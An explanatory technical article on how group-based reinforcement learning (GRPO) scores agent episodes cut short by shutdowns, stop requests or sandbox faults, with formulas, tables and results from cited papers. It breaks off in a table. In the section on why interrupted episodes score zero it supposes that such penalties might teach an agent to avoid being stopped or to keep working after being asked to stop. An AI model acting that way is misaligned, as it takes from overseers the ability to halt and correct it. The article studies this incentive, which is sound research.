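# How Group-Based Reinforcement Learning Penalizes Interrupted Episodes

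## Group-based reinforcement learning and interrupted episodes

Group-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt the same task several times and scoring each attempt against the others. Its best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). By 2026 many developers were using it to train agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools and reading the results. An agent's attempt can last many minutes, and sometimes something outside the model ends it early. The trainer still has to score the unfinished attempt, and usually gives it zero, the same score as a failed attempt.

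Suppose a trainer starts eight attempts to fix the same software bug, giving each the same bug report and its own sandbox (an isolated computer with a copy of the code). Three attempts produce a working fix and four produce a patch that doesn't work. In the eighth, the agent has found the faulty function and is halfway through rewriting it when an operator shuts the session down to free the machine. The grader runs the project's tests on the half-written code, they fail, and it records a 0, so in the training data the eighth attempt looks the same as the four bad patches.

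Apart from the shutdown, this is ordinary practice. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a sandbox service with measurements from 122 production training runs, describes the same sequence. Once the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox, runs the tests there and turns the result into a reward for GRPO.

### From a reward to an update

The policy is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. An episode is one attempt by the policy at a task, from the prompt to the last action. When the episode ends, the grader assigns an outcome reward, a single number that depends only on the result. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) uses the strictest version, in which the reward is 1 if all of the task's held-out tests pass and 0 otherwise.

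Training should raise the average reward, J. The parameters of the model affect that average only through the probabilities of the episodes, and the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of J is therefore itself an average over episodes that the policy produces:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log p(episode) ]

Here R is the episode's reward, and ∇ log p(episode), the score, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that episode's tokens more likely. This expression is the policy gradient. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, the trainer samples some episodes, multiplies each score by the reward, and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. The trainer doesn't need a model of the sandbox, because the sandbox's replies don't depend on the parameters and their terms drop out of the gradient.

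The plain estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the policy already solves a task 95 times in 100, almost every sampled episode has reward 1, so almost every update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it did. The rare failures are multiplied by 0 and contribute nothing. To measure whether an episode did better or worse than the policy usually does on that task, the trainer subtracts a baseline b from the reward and multiplies the score by the advantage, R − b. This doesn't change the estimate on average. The probabilities of all possible episodes sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the expected score is zero, and any b that does not depend on the sampled episode cancels out. The subtraction does change individual updates, and its effect on failures matters most here. An episode with reward 0 contributes nothing without a baseline, but it has a negative weight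 whenever the baseline is above zero.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, it comes from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO in February 2024, had two complaints about this. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a heavy load of memory and computation. And since the reward usually arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train the value model to be accurate at every token before that. Their replacement is simple. The trainer samples a group of G outputs for the same question and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline, on the reasoning that the siblings' results already show how well the current policy does on that question. The advantage of output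 i is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the output's own reward and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and the standard deviation of all G rewards. The numerator alone is the mean-centered advantage, and the whole fraction is the normalized advantage. An output above the group's mean becomes more likely, one below it becomes less likely, and if all the rewards are equal the group has no effect on the policy through its rewards.

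This choice departs slightly from the theory because the group's mean includes the output's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the sampled episode. In the numerator, rᵢ − mean(r) equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the mean of the other outputs. With groups of eight, the mean-centered estimate is therefore on average seven eighths of the true gradient and points the same way. Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger departure, since the standard deviation varies with the rewards sampled in each group.

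GRPO's full objective combines the advantage with two restraints on the policy. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy, and it penalizes divergence from a reference model. Neither changes how the reward enters the objective. Pu and colleagues made one update per batch and logged a ratio of exactly 1 throughout their main run, so the clip never acted and the reward term reduced to the plain policy gradient. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists the divergence penalty as off by default, but Pu and colleagues keep a light one and lost about seven points on their main benchmark without it.

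Shao and colleagues developed this method for school and competition mathematics. They sampled 64 answers to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Answers that short leave little time for an interruption.

### GRPO for agents

The method has since spread well beyond mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, and Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, call it the dominant family of methods for fine-tuning language models on preferences and outcomes. These judgments concern published work, much of it on open models, and closed laboratories disclose less about their training methods. Many variants keep the comparison within the group and change other parts of the method. Hugging Face's *Paper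 Index* gives settings for several, including GSPO, which measures the probability ratio over whole outputs instead of single tokens. Among the variants built for agents, *MetaResearcher* (2026) lists GiGPO, which forms groups within groups, and AT-GRPO, which groups by agent and by turn when several agents work together.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes an exception, a method that uses only one episode per task. The method's developers report better results than GRPO on coding and reasoning benchmarks, and used it in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Because the method has no other episodes of the same task to compare an episode with, it must use a different comparison.

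*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that the GRPO algorithm does not change when the output becomes a long exchange with an environment. The episodes, however, become much longer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such training assigns credit, an answer to an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while an agent's episode lasts from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one software-repair set-up, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

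Much of that text is file listings, error messages, test output and other material the model did not write. Training on those tokens would teach the model to predict terminal output, so trainers usually mask them, which means setting their loss to zero. *RL Algorithms for Agents*, the documentation of the open training framework rLLM, describes a procedure that masks everything the model did not generate, including the system prompt and the environment's replies, and computes the loss on the rest.

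After the last turn, the trainer converts the episode's single reward into an advantage and applies it to every token the model wrote. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), whose GRPO baseline uses groups of eight software-repair attempts, explicitly includes the reasoning and tool calls among these tokens. Zhang objects that if an agent makes one bad tool call early on and then acts correctly for dozens of turns, the trainer penalizes the good turns as much as the bad one. The objection applies at least as strongly when something outside the model cuts an episode short, because the model may not have taken any wrong action.

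The size of the penalty on each of those tokens also depends on how the loss is averaged. GRPO as Shao and colleagues wrote it averages the loss within each output before averaging across outputs, so all outputs have equal weight and each token in a short output counts for more. Pu and colleagues instead pool the tokens of the whole batch so that long episodes that recover from errors keep their weight. An interrupted episode is often shorter than it would have been, so each of its tokens takes a larger share of the penalty under the original averaging, whereas under pooling they weigh the same as any others.

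### What interrupts an episode

A hidden interruption is one that the agent can neither foresee nor influence. The operator's shutdown in the opening example is hidden if the choice of session had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. No message about the shutdown appears in the agent's context, and nothing the agent could have written would have changed its probability.

A stop request is an instruction that the agent sees and can obey or ignore. Suppose the operator had typed a message into the eighth session asking the agent to leave the code alone and finish there. If the agent complies, the function stays broken and the tests fail, but if it carries on and completes the rewrite, the tests may well pass. The test-based reward doesn't account for the request, so the agent's own decision about whether to stop can determine whether it receives 0 or 1.

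Failures of the training infrastructure are the best documented of the three. An audit reported in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that roughly 16% of a sample of early training episodes contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. In the worst cases, a single error left the agent with empty observations for about forty steps. Longer episodes are more likely to be affected. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an agent-training run with a probability of 0.5% and found that about 9% of episodes were affected, enough to visibly disturb the validation curves. If each step carries an independent 0.5% risk, an episode of about nineteen steps has a 9% chance of being affected, and an episode of 64 steps has a chance of more than 25%.

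An infrastructure failure often interrupts an episode without the agent seeing it, but not always. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an injected out-of-memory error reached the model as an ordinary tool result. The model mistook it for a problem with the task and changed its next action, so it never got to the real bug. Pu and colleagues note that a policy that executes arbitrary code can also cause every failure that the infrastructure can, for instance by writing an infinite loop or exhausting its own memory. They score such cases as failures and drop an episode only when the server attributes the fault to itself, a rule they describe as a heuristic. Failures caused by the policy can't be cleanly separated from those caused by the infrastructure, and a policy can learn from the crashes it causes.

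Time and step limits can also act like interruptions, since an episode that reaches one ends wherever it is. However, an agent that often meets the same limit may learn to work within it.

### Why the default is zero

A binary reward gives interrupted episodes a zero without anyone deciding to penalize them. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A half-finished repair fails the tests, and a session that ends before producing a patch leaves nothing to test, so both score 0. Pu and colleagues say they treat server faults separately because, with a binary reward, the estimator cannot tell a server crash from a real failure by the agent.

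An interrupted episode does not have to receive a zero, however, since the agent may have done the work before the interruption. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports that 11.8% of the graded attempts that ran out of time pass anyway, because the grader judges the state the agent left behind. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would give some unfinished episodes partial credit, though Pu and colleagues avoid it because they argue that partial progress can still lead in the wrong direction. *iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "unjudged", to the pass and fail in its grading rules, and the training system in *ClawGym II* (2026) discards episodes with explicit sandbox failures before it computes any advantage. Each of these approaches takes extra work, and the trainer has to know that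 an interruption occurred.

Without that work, the eighth attempt gets a reward of 0, which is compared with its group's mean of three eighths. The reward is 0 because an operator needed a machine and stopped the attempt, but the resulting negative advantage applies to everything the model wrote, including the turns in which it found the faulty function. This might teach the policy to avoid being stopped or to carry on when someone asks it to stop, or it might only add noise.

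## How a reward of zero becomes a negative advantage

A grader that gives only 0 or 1 never gives a penalty, so the interrupted attempt's negative advantage comes entirely from the comparison with its siblings. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) likens this to the common PPO practice of giving wrong answers a negative reward. The PPO trainer chooses the size of that reward (−0.5 in the paper), whereas in GRPO the size of the penalty depends on how many siblings succeed.

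### The two values

With rewards of 0 and 1, a mixed group has only two different advantages, and both depend only on G and k. The mean reward is k/G. A success lies 1 − k/G above the mean and a zero lies k/G below it. Averaging the squares of these distances over the k successes and the G − k zeros gives the variance, (k/G)(1 − k/G), and its square root is the standard deviation:

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

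Dividing each distance by σ gives the normalized advantages:

reward 0: A₋ = −(k/G) / σ = −√(k / (G − k))

reward 1: A₊ = (1 − k/G) / σ = √((G − k) / k)

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives these values as a step toward a result about the whole update. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses them in terms of the group's success rate. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

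| Successes k | Standard deviation σ | Normalized advantage of a zero | Normalized advantage of a success | Mean-centered advantage of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.500 |
| 5 | 0.48 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −0.625 |
| 6 | 0.43 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.750 |
| 7 | 0.33 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 |

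Two implementation details matter little here. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the variance makes the normalized values about 6% smaller in groups of eight, and trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

In the bug-fix example k is 3, so the interrupted attempt gets a normalized advantage of −0.77, the same as each of the four bad patches. The shutdown changes the siblings' advantages too. If the operator had let the agent finish and its fix had passed the tests, k would have been 4. Each success would then have had an advantage of +1.00 instead of +1.29, and each bad patch −1.00 instead of −0.77.

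### Why an interruption costs most on easy tasks

An interrupted episode has an advantage of −0.38 when one of its seven siblings succeeds and −2.65, seven times as much, when all of them do, although the operator did the same thing both times. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so the negative ones add up to the same magnitude as the positive ones. With k successes in a group of G episodes, that magnitude is √(k(G − k)), which is 2.65 for both k = 1 and k = 7. It is split among seven zeros when there is one success, but falls entirely on the interrupted episode when there are seven.

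The mean-centered penalty also grows sevenfold, from −0.125 to −0.875, so normalization doesn't cause that growth. Dividing by σ makes every penalty in the table two to three times larger, by the largest factor at the two ends. A mean-centered penalty is always smaller than 1, but the largest normalized penalty grows with group size G. It is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in groups of eight, 3.87 in groups of sixteen and 7.94 in the groups of 64 that Shao and colleagues used for mathematics.

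An interrupted episode is penalized most on tasks that the agent already solves reliably. The size of the penalty depends on how many siblings succeed, which is partly luck, so the figures here are averages. If each of the seven siblings independently solves the task with probability 5%, the interrupted episode's normalized advantage is −0.12 on average, counting groups without a success as zero. The average is −0.93 at a success rate of 50% and −2.35 at 95%.

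On those tasks the interruption may create the whole update. If the eighth episode had finished and passed like the other seven, all eight rewards would have been equal and the group would have had no effect. Because of the shutdown, the trainer pushes the policy away from the interrupted episode with a weight of −2.65 and toward the other seven with a weight of +0.38 each.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern with real errors. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and compared its advantages before training and after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most samples came to have small positive advantages, while wrong answers became rarer and had large negative ones. Interruptions add a further problem, because on a mastered task, where a zero gets the largest penalty, the few remaining zeros mostly have nothing to do with the agent's ability. Suppose that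 operators stop 5% of all episodes at random and that every stopped episode gets a zero. On a task that the agent solves 99% of the time when nobody stops it, interruptions account for about 84% of the zeros. On a task that it solves 20% of the time, they account for about 6%.

### The update as successes minus failures

Bay and Yearick add up the contributions of all the episodes in a group, and the result is simple. Let sᵢ be the score of episode i, the direction in parameter space that makes its tokens more likely. Let s₊ be the mean score of the k successes and s₋ the mean score of the G − k zeros. The group's update is the average of the scores, each multiplied by its advantage:

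g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ

Every success has the advantage A₊, and the successes' scores sum to k·s₊. Every zero has the advantage A₋, and the zeros' scores sum to (G − k)·s₋. Therefore

g = (1/G) [ A₊ · k · s₊ + A₋ · (G − k) · s₋ ]

Before simplification the two advantages are A₊ = (G − k)/(Gσ) and A₋ = −k/(Gσ). Substituting them gives both terms the same coefficient apart from the sign:

g = [ k(G − k) / (G²σ) ] · (s₊ − s₋)

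Since σ² = k(G − k)/G², the coefficient in square brackets is σ²/σ, and

g = σ (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds exactly for any policy, as long as the rewards are 0 or 1 and the group contains both. They leave out GRPO's clipping and divergence penalty, which is reasonable for the first update on a batch. If the loss averages over each output's tokens, as in the original GRPO, sᵢ is the average of the token scores instead of their sum, and the algebra is the same. Advantages that are mean-centered but not divided by σ give the same gradient direction, with σ² in place of σ.

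The identity treats an interrupted episode like any other failure and includes it only in s₋. In the bug-fix group, it is one of five failures, so it makes up a fifth of the average that the update pushes the policy away from. In a group with seven successes, it is the only zero, and the update is 0.33 times the difference between the mean score of the successes and the score of the interrupted episode. The update makes anything that set that episode apart from the others less likely, whether or not it had anything to do with the interruption. If the agent read more of the code before editing than it did in the other episodes, the update discourages reading more of the code.

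The update penalizes the interrupted episode's actions less when other episodes in the group share them, because the two averages partly cancel. If all eight attempts open with the same command, its score is the same vector in each, so it appears equally in s₊ and s₋ and drops out of the difference. The update therefore doesn't penalize the agent's most standard moves, even though the trainer multiplies their scores by a negative number in one episode.

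This protection depends on how the trainer averages the loss. Under the original GRPO averaging, each token's weight is its episode's advantage divided by the episode's length. Suppose eight episodes begin with the same command. Seven succeed, each L tokens long, and an operator stops the eighth after L/2 tokens. The successes together give each token of the command a weight of 7 × 0.38/L, or about 2.65/L, while the interrupted episode gives it −2.65/(L/2), or about −5.29/L. The sum is negative, so the update makes the command less likely even though seven of the eight episodes succeeded. If the loss instead pools the tokens of the whole batch, the two weights cancel exactly. Under the original averaging, the penalty is still small if the model was almost certain to write the command, because the gradient of a nearly certain token's log-probability is close to zero.

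### One weight for good and bad steps

Cancellation doesn't protect useful work that the siblings did differently or not at all. In the eighth attempt, the agent's search for the faulty function and its half of a correct repair get the same advantage of −0.77 as a malformed command would. Zhang objected to this practice of giving every step in an episode the same credit. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports experiments on how much it harms agents in ordinary training, where the concern is useful exploration in failed episodes and harmful steps in successful ones.

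*TRIAGE* keeps the GRPO advantage and adds a small correction to it at each step. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters labels each step after reading up to five steps on either side of it, without seeing the final outcome. Decisive progress gets +1, useful exploration +0.5, a harmless step that changes nothing −0.1, and a harmful or redundant step −0.5. The trainer multiplies this number by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the environment, adds it to the episode's advantage, and then rescales the advantages across the batch.

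In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 87.5% of the time, against 79.6% with plain GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it succeeded 77.2% of the time, against 70.1%. All four figures are averages over ten runs. Doubling the number of plain GRPO training steps closed only about half of each gap. The correction needs a good judge, however. When the same judge model labeled the agent's steps without reasoning first, both success rates fell below those of plain GRPO.

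Most of the gain came from successful episodes. Removing the penalty for harmful steps lowered performance by 6.1 points in ALFWorld and 4.1 in WebShop, while removing the bonus for exploration lowered it by 1.7 points in each. The exploration bonus applies in successes as well as failures, so 1.7 points is only a rough measure of what agents lose when GRPO penalizes useful exploration in failed episodes. It suggests that the loss is modest when the agent caused the failure.

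The harm is probably greater for interrupted episodes. Two annotators labeled 135 steps by hand for *TRIAGE*, and none of the steps from failed episodes in that sample counted as decisive progress. But an agent that an operator stops halfway through a correct repair may have made a lot of decisive progress. If its siblings all succeeded, a correction with the factor of 0.2 would do little for that agent, raising the advantage of a decisive step only from −2.65 to −2.45 before the trainer rescales the batch.

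Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, partly defend whole-episode credit. A flawed step can occur in a successful episode and get a positive advantage there, but it occurs more often in failures, and they work out the average. Suppose the agent takes some action with probability q, and the action raises the probability of failure by r. An episode with the action has an expected reward lower by r than an episode without it. The average reward over all episodes is lower by only qr, because only a fraction q of them contain the action. Episodes with the action therefore fall short of the average by r − qr, or r(1 − q). Weighting this by how often the action occurs gives its expected advantage, before any division by the standard deviation:

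−q · r · (1 − q)

This is negative whenever r is above zero and the agent doesn't take the action every time, so GRPO should on average discourage flawed steps without assigning credit to individual steps. The same algebra applies to interruptions. An action that raises the probability of a shutdown by r has the same expected advantage as a mistake that raises the probability of a broken patch by r. If an action is unrelated to the shutdown, r is zero and so is the expected advantage, although the advantage in any single group is not.

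The formula also corrects ingrained habits only weakly. With r = 0.2, an action that the agent takes half the time has an expected advantage of −0.05. For an action that it takes 95% of the time, the expected advantage is between −0.01 and 0, because almost all the siblings do the same thing and there are few different episodes to compare with.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so when an update lowers the probability of the token the model wrote, the probability of at least one other token must rise. The reward doesn't determine which. Suppose that at some turn of the interrupted episode the agent had three options, each a single token for simplicity. The policy gave a probability of 60% to editing the function, 30% to running the tests and 10% to submitting the patch, and the agent edited the function.

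The model computes these probabilities from one number per option, called a logit, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (the softmax function). The gradient of the chosen option's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit, where p is its probability, and −q with respect to any other option's logit, where q is that other option's probability. A negative advantage reverses these signs, so the logit for editing falls in proportion to 0.4, while those for testing and submitting rise in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1. If the learning rate times the advantage is −0.5, the new probabilities are 52%, 37% and 11%. Most of the lost probability goes to testing, which the policy already ranked second. No sibling ran the tests from this point, so there is no evidence from the group that testing would have been better than editing.

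A positive advantage doesn't leave this gap, because it raises the probability of an action the agent took in an episode the grader has judged. In a mixed group, the successes do supply a direction (s₊ in the identity), but mainly for the situations they passed through. Eight attempts at a bug start from the same prompt, but within a few turns each has its own sequence of file listings and test output. After that, the interrupted episode's tokens have negative weights in contexts that no other attempt reached.

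Redistribution can even make a bad action more likely. Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified policy with three actions, one badly flawed, one mildly flawed and one good. The strong push against the worst action frees probability for the other two, so the mildly flawed action can become more likely even though its advantage is negative. They prove that the good action always gains probability relative to the mildly flawed one, so the flaws should shrink in the long run. However, the theorem concerns expected advantages, so it doesn't rule out a single group in which the good action gets the largest penalty because someone stopped its episode.

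The effects also spread beyond the episode, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, where successive prompts differ by little more than one new observation and the agent has few possible actions. They took one gradient step on a single prompt and action, then measured how action probabilities changed for other prompts. The probabilities shifted noticeably, most strongly for the same action. In their account, this leakage explains why some flawed actions persist after training, since updates that favor good actions also strengthen similar flawed ones.

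To reduce the leakage, they trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad alongside its main task, which should make the model represent the two differently. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average ALFWorld success rate rose from 80.8% with GRPO to 86.5%, and on task categories absent from training it rose from 69.7% to 81.5%. These gains are consistent with the account but don't prove it, since practice at judging actions could help an agent in other ways. They did measure the leakage directly, however, and nothing in the mechanism restricts it to positive updates. If a trainer penalizes an ordinary edit because a session ended after it, similar edits on other bugs should also become slightly less likely.

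It is easier to tell where the probability goes when the model ends its own output, which it does with a special ending token. Fatemi and colleagues prove that under a negative advantage, lowering the probability of that token reduces the GRPO loss. Every other token continues the response, so wrong answers push the policy toward longer responses. They illustrate the same tendency with PPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Each attempt scored −0.5, and the loss fell as the responses grew longer. After a hidden shutdown, there may be no final ending token to penalize, because the operator ended the episode. If the agent obeys a stop request, its closing message and ending token both receive the negative advantage.

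Negative updates also don't fade with repetition as positive ones do. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. It shrinks to zero as p approaches 1 but grows toward 1 as p approaches 0, so negative updates keep pushing the logit down. This usually does limited damage, because the policy stops sampling a token once it becomes improbable, so later batches don't contain it. But if the trainer makes several updates from one batch, the token stays in the data throughout.

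GRPO's clip addresses this using the importance ratio, which is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Zhou, Lu and colleagues state that when the advantage is negative, the clip stops the downward push on the token's probability once the ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is the width of the clip.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several agent tasks with different versions of GRPO, treating each turn of an episode as a separate sequence. Two of the versions, SAPO and CISPO, clip more loosely, keeping some of the gradient from tokens outside the clipping range. In ALFWorld, both learned faster than GRPO at first but collapsed at around step 130. Their gradients exploded, and the agents stopped producing validly formatted actions. Final success was 25.2% for SAPO and 54.4% for CISPO, against 62.4% for GRPO.

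Wang and colleagues traced the collapse of SAPO to sequences with negative advantages and low importance ratios. The policy had already moved away from these sequences, and the trainer continued to push them down. Their share of the policy's drift from its reference model grew suddenly during the collapse. Masking them raised success to 76.9% for SAPO and 78.9% for CISPO, close to the 78.6% reached by GSPO, which clips whole sequences. A stronger divergence penalty and a larger update batch helped SAPO much less and made CISPO worse. This is good evidence that negative advantages can destabilize this type of training, but Wang and colleagues did not sort the sequences by cause of failure, so their experiment does not show how much interruptions contribute. The mask depends only on the importance ratio and the sign of the advantage, so it removes both interrupted episodes and real failures,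 and only after the policy has already moved away from them.

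## Groups in which every episode scores zero

An interrupted episode gets a negative advantage only when at least one of its siblings succeeds. If a power cut stops all eight attempts at the bug, or the bug is simply too hard for the agent, every reward is 0. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0, and each episode's advantage is

A = (0 − 0) / (0 + ε) = 0

The constant ε in the denominator doesn't affect the result, since zero divided by any positive number is zero. Subtracting the mean without dividing also gives 0. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) proves that GRPO's clipped and unclipped terms are both multiples of the advantage, so clipping makes no difference. Eight successes give the same result, because each reward and the mean are both 1.

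A well-trained value model, of the kind PPO uses, would penalize these episodes. Suppose the policy normally solves the bug 95 times in 100, and then the power cut ends all eight attempts. The value model would predict a reward of about 0.95, so all eight episodes would get advantages of about −0.95. GRPO computes its baseline only from the eight siblings' rewards, so the baseline doesn't reflect how often the agent usually solves this bug.

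### What still changes the model

A zero advantage removes only the part of the gradient that comes from rewards. Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that GRPO objectives typically also contain the divergence penalty, which doesn't depend on rewards. In an all-zero group, only this penalty affects the policy, pulling it back toward its reference model and slightly weakening both good and bad habits learned in training. If the trainer omits the penalty, as He, Sun and colleagues (2026) do in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an all-zero group contributes nothing to the gradient.

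A group in which every episode scores zero still dilutes the update. The loss is an average over all the episodes in the batch, so an episode with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but counts in the divisor. Zhai and Wang measured this effect while training a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. They dropped some of the groups whose episodes all scored the same, which cut the share of zero-advantage episodes from about 40% to about 28%, and the size of the gradient rose by a factor of 1.16. Dilution alone would give a factor of 0.72/0.60, or 1.2. An outage that makes every episode in a quarter of a batch's groups score zero should therefore shrink the update by about a quarter, unless the trainer removes those groups before averaging.

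### How often all the siblings agree

If each episode succeeds independently with probability p, all G siblings succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a uniform group is the sum:

P(uniform) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate on the task | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
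| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The formula treats easy and hard tasks alike, but an all-zero group is the more serious problem. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group of successes already contains the desired behavior, whereas an all-zero group has no successful episode to reinforce.

Long tasks produce many all-zero groups. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* analyzes a task that requires H correct actions in a row, where the policy chooses each one with probability a. An episode succeeds with probability a^H, so with G episodes per group, it takes 1/(1 − (1 − a^H)^G) groups on average to get one with a success. With a = 0.8 and groups of eight, that is about 11 groups for a task of 20 actions and about 940 for a task of 40. If each action also carries an independent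 0.5% risk of a crash, the effective value of a falls to 0.796, and the 40-action task takes about 1,150 groups.

Episodes in a larger group are less likely to all get the same score, but larger groups use more attempts on each task. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares ways of dividing the same 102,400 attempts in experiments with small models. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned the target skill, but with groups of 256 on only 400 problems, 1 of 10 did. The paper's explanation is that a second success in the same group adds little because the first already sets the direction of the update.

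Calculating the uniform rate from the average success rate gives too low a figure because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent solves half of its tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%, for which the table gives a uniform rate of 0.8% with groups of eight, but 43% of the groups will be uniform. This happens because p^G + (1 − p)^G is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, use this inequality to prove that the real rate can't be lower than the one calculated from average success. They also prove a lower bound on the gap that grows with the variance of p across tasks.

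Both of their measurements on GSM8K show a large gap between the predicted and measured shares of uniform groups. With groups of two and an average success rate of 32.5%, the predicted share was 56% and the measured share was 90%. Their 9-billion-parameter model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%. With groups of four and a success rate of about 25%, the predicted share was 32% and the share in the training log was 69%. Xin found a wider gap in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between 65% and 67% of those groups were uniform, depending on the grader, against a prediction of 9% to 10%.

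### Measured rates

The measurement closest to the bug-fix example comes from *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding model repaired bugs that a second model had planted in software repositories. The table shows this result alongside three others.

| Source | Setting | G | All zero | All one | Uniform in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Software repair, 63 groups | 4 | 74.6% | 4.8% | 79.4% |
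| Nie and colleagues | GSM8K, 800 groups from one training run | 4 | 54.75% | 14.5% | 69.25% |
| Bay and Yearick | Big-Math, 215,608 mathematics problems | 8 | not given | not given | 44% |
| Zhai and Wang | ALFWorld agents, 100 groups | 8 | 25% | 14% | 39% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to published solve rates for Big-Math, without training a model on it. The solve rates came from an 8-billion-parameter model that had attempted each problem 64 times. On the same data, the rate is 59% for groups of four and still 17% for groups of 64. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and no group size would help with those. Zhai and Wang's figure comes from groups they collected before training, but the rate also averaged about 40% over 60 iterations of training.

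The rate depends heavily on the tasks, and so does the balance between the two kinds of uniform group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of prompts gave any learning signal in training on tool calls, and that many of the others were tasks the model got right on every attempt. An all-zero group doesn't prove that a task is impossible. When Liang and colleagues gave their 47 all-zero repair tasks to another model, it solved 17 of them at least once in four attempts.

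A high share of uniform groups tends to accompany poor results. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at successive checkpoints. The share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with test performance relative to the better version. This doesn't show that all-zero groups caused the lower scores, since a weaker policy fails more problems. Across 245 configurations, He and colleagues found that the rate early in training explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But those configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both the rate and the accuracy.

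Changing the group size gives better evidence. Nie and colleagues trained with groups of four for 200 steps, and accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. The larger groups also used more attempts per problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uniform groups, but the formula predicts this improvement if uniform groups were limiting training.

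None of these measurements shows whether a group scored all zeros because the task was too hard or because of an outage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, advises logging the share of uniform groups from the first step. Logging all-zero and all-one groups separately helps detect interruptions, because a sudden rise in all-zero groups on tasks that the agent usually solves suggests an outage.

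### Shared and individual interruptions

The formula assumes that siblings succeed or fail independently. An event that stops all of them breaks this assumption and has a very different effect from separate shutdowns. Suppose the agent always fixes a certain bug when nobody interferes, and an operator stops some of the eight attempts before they finish.

| Attempts stopped | Successes k | Normalized advantage of each stopped attempt | Normalized advantage of each success |
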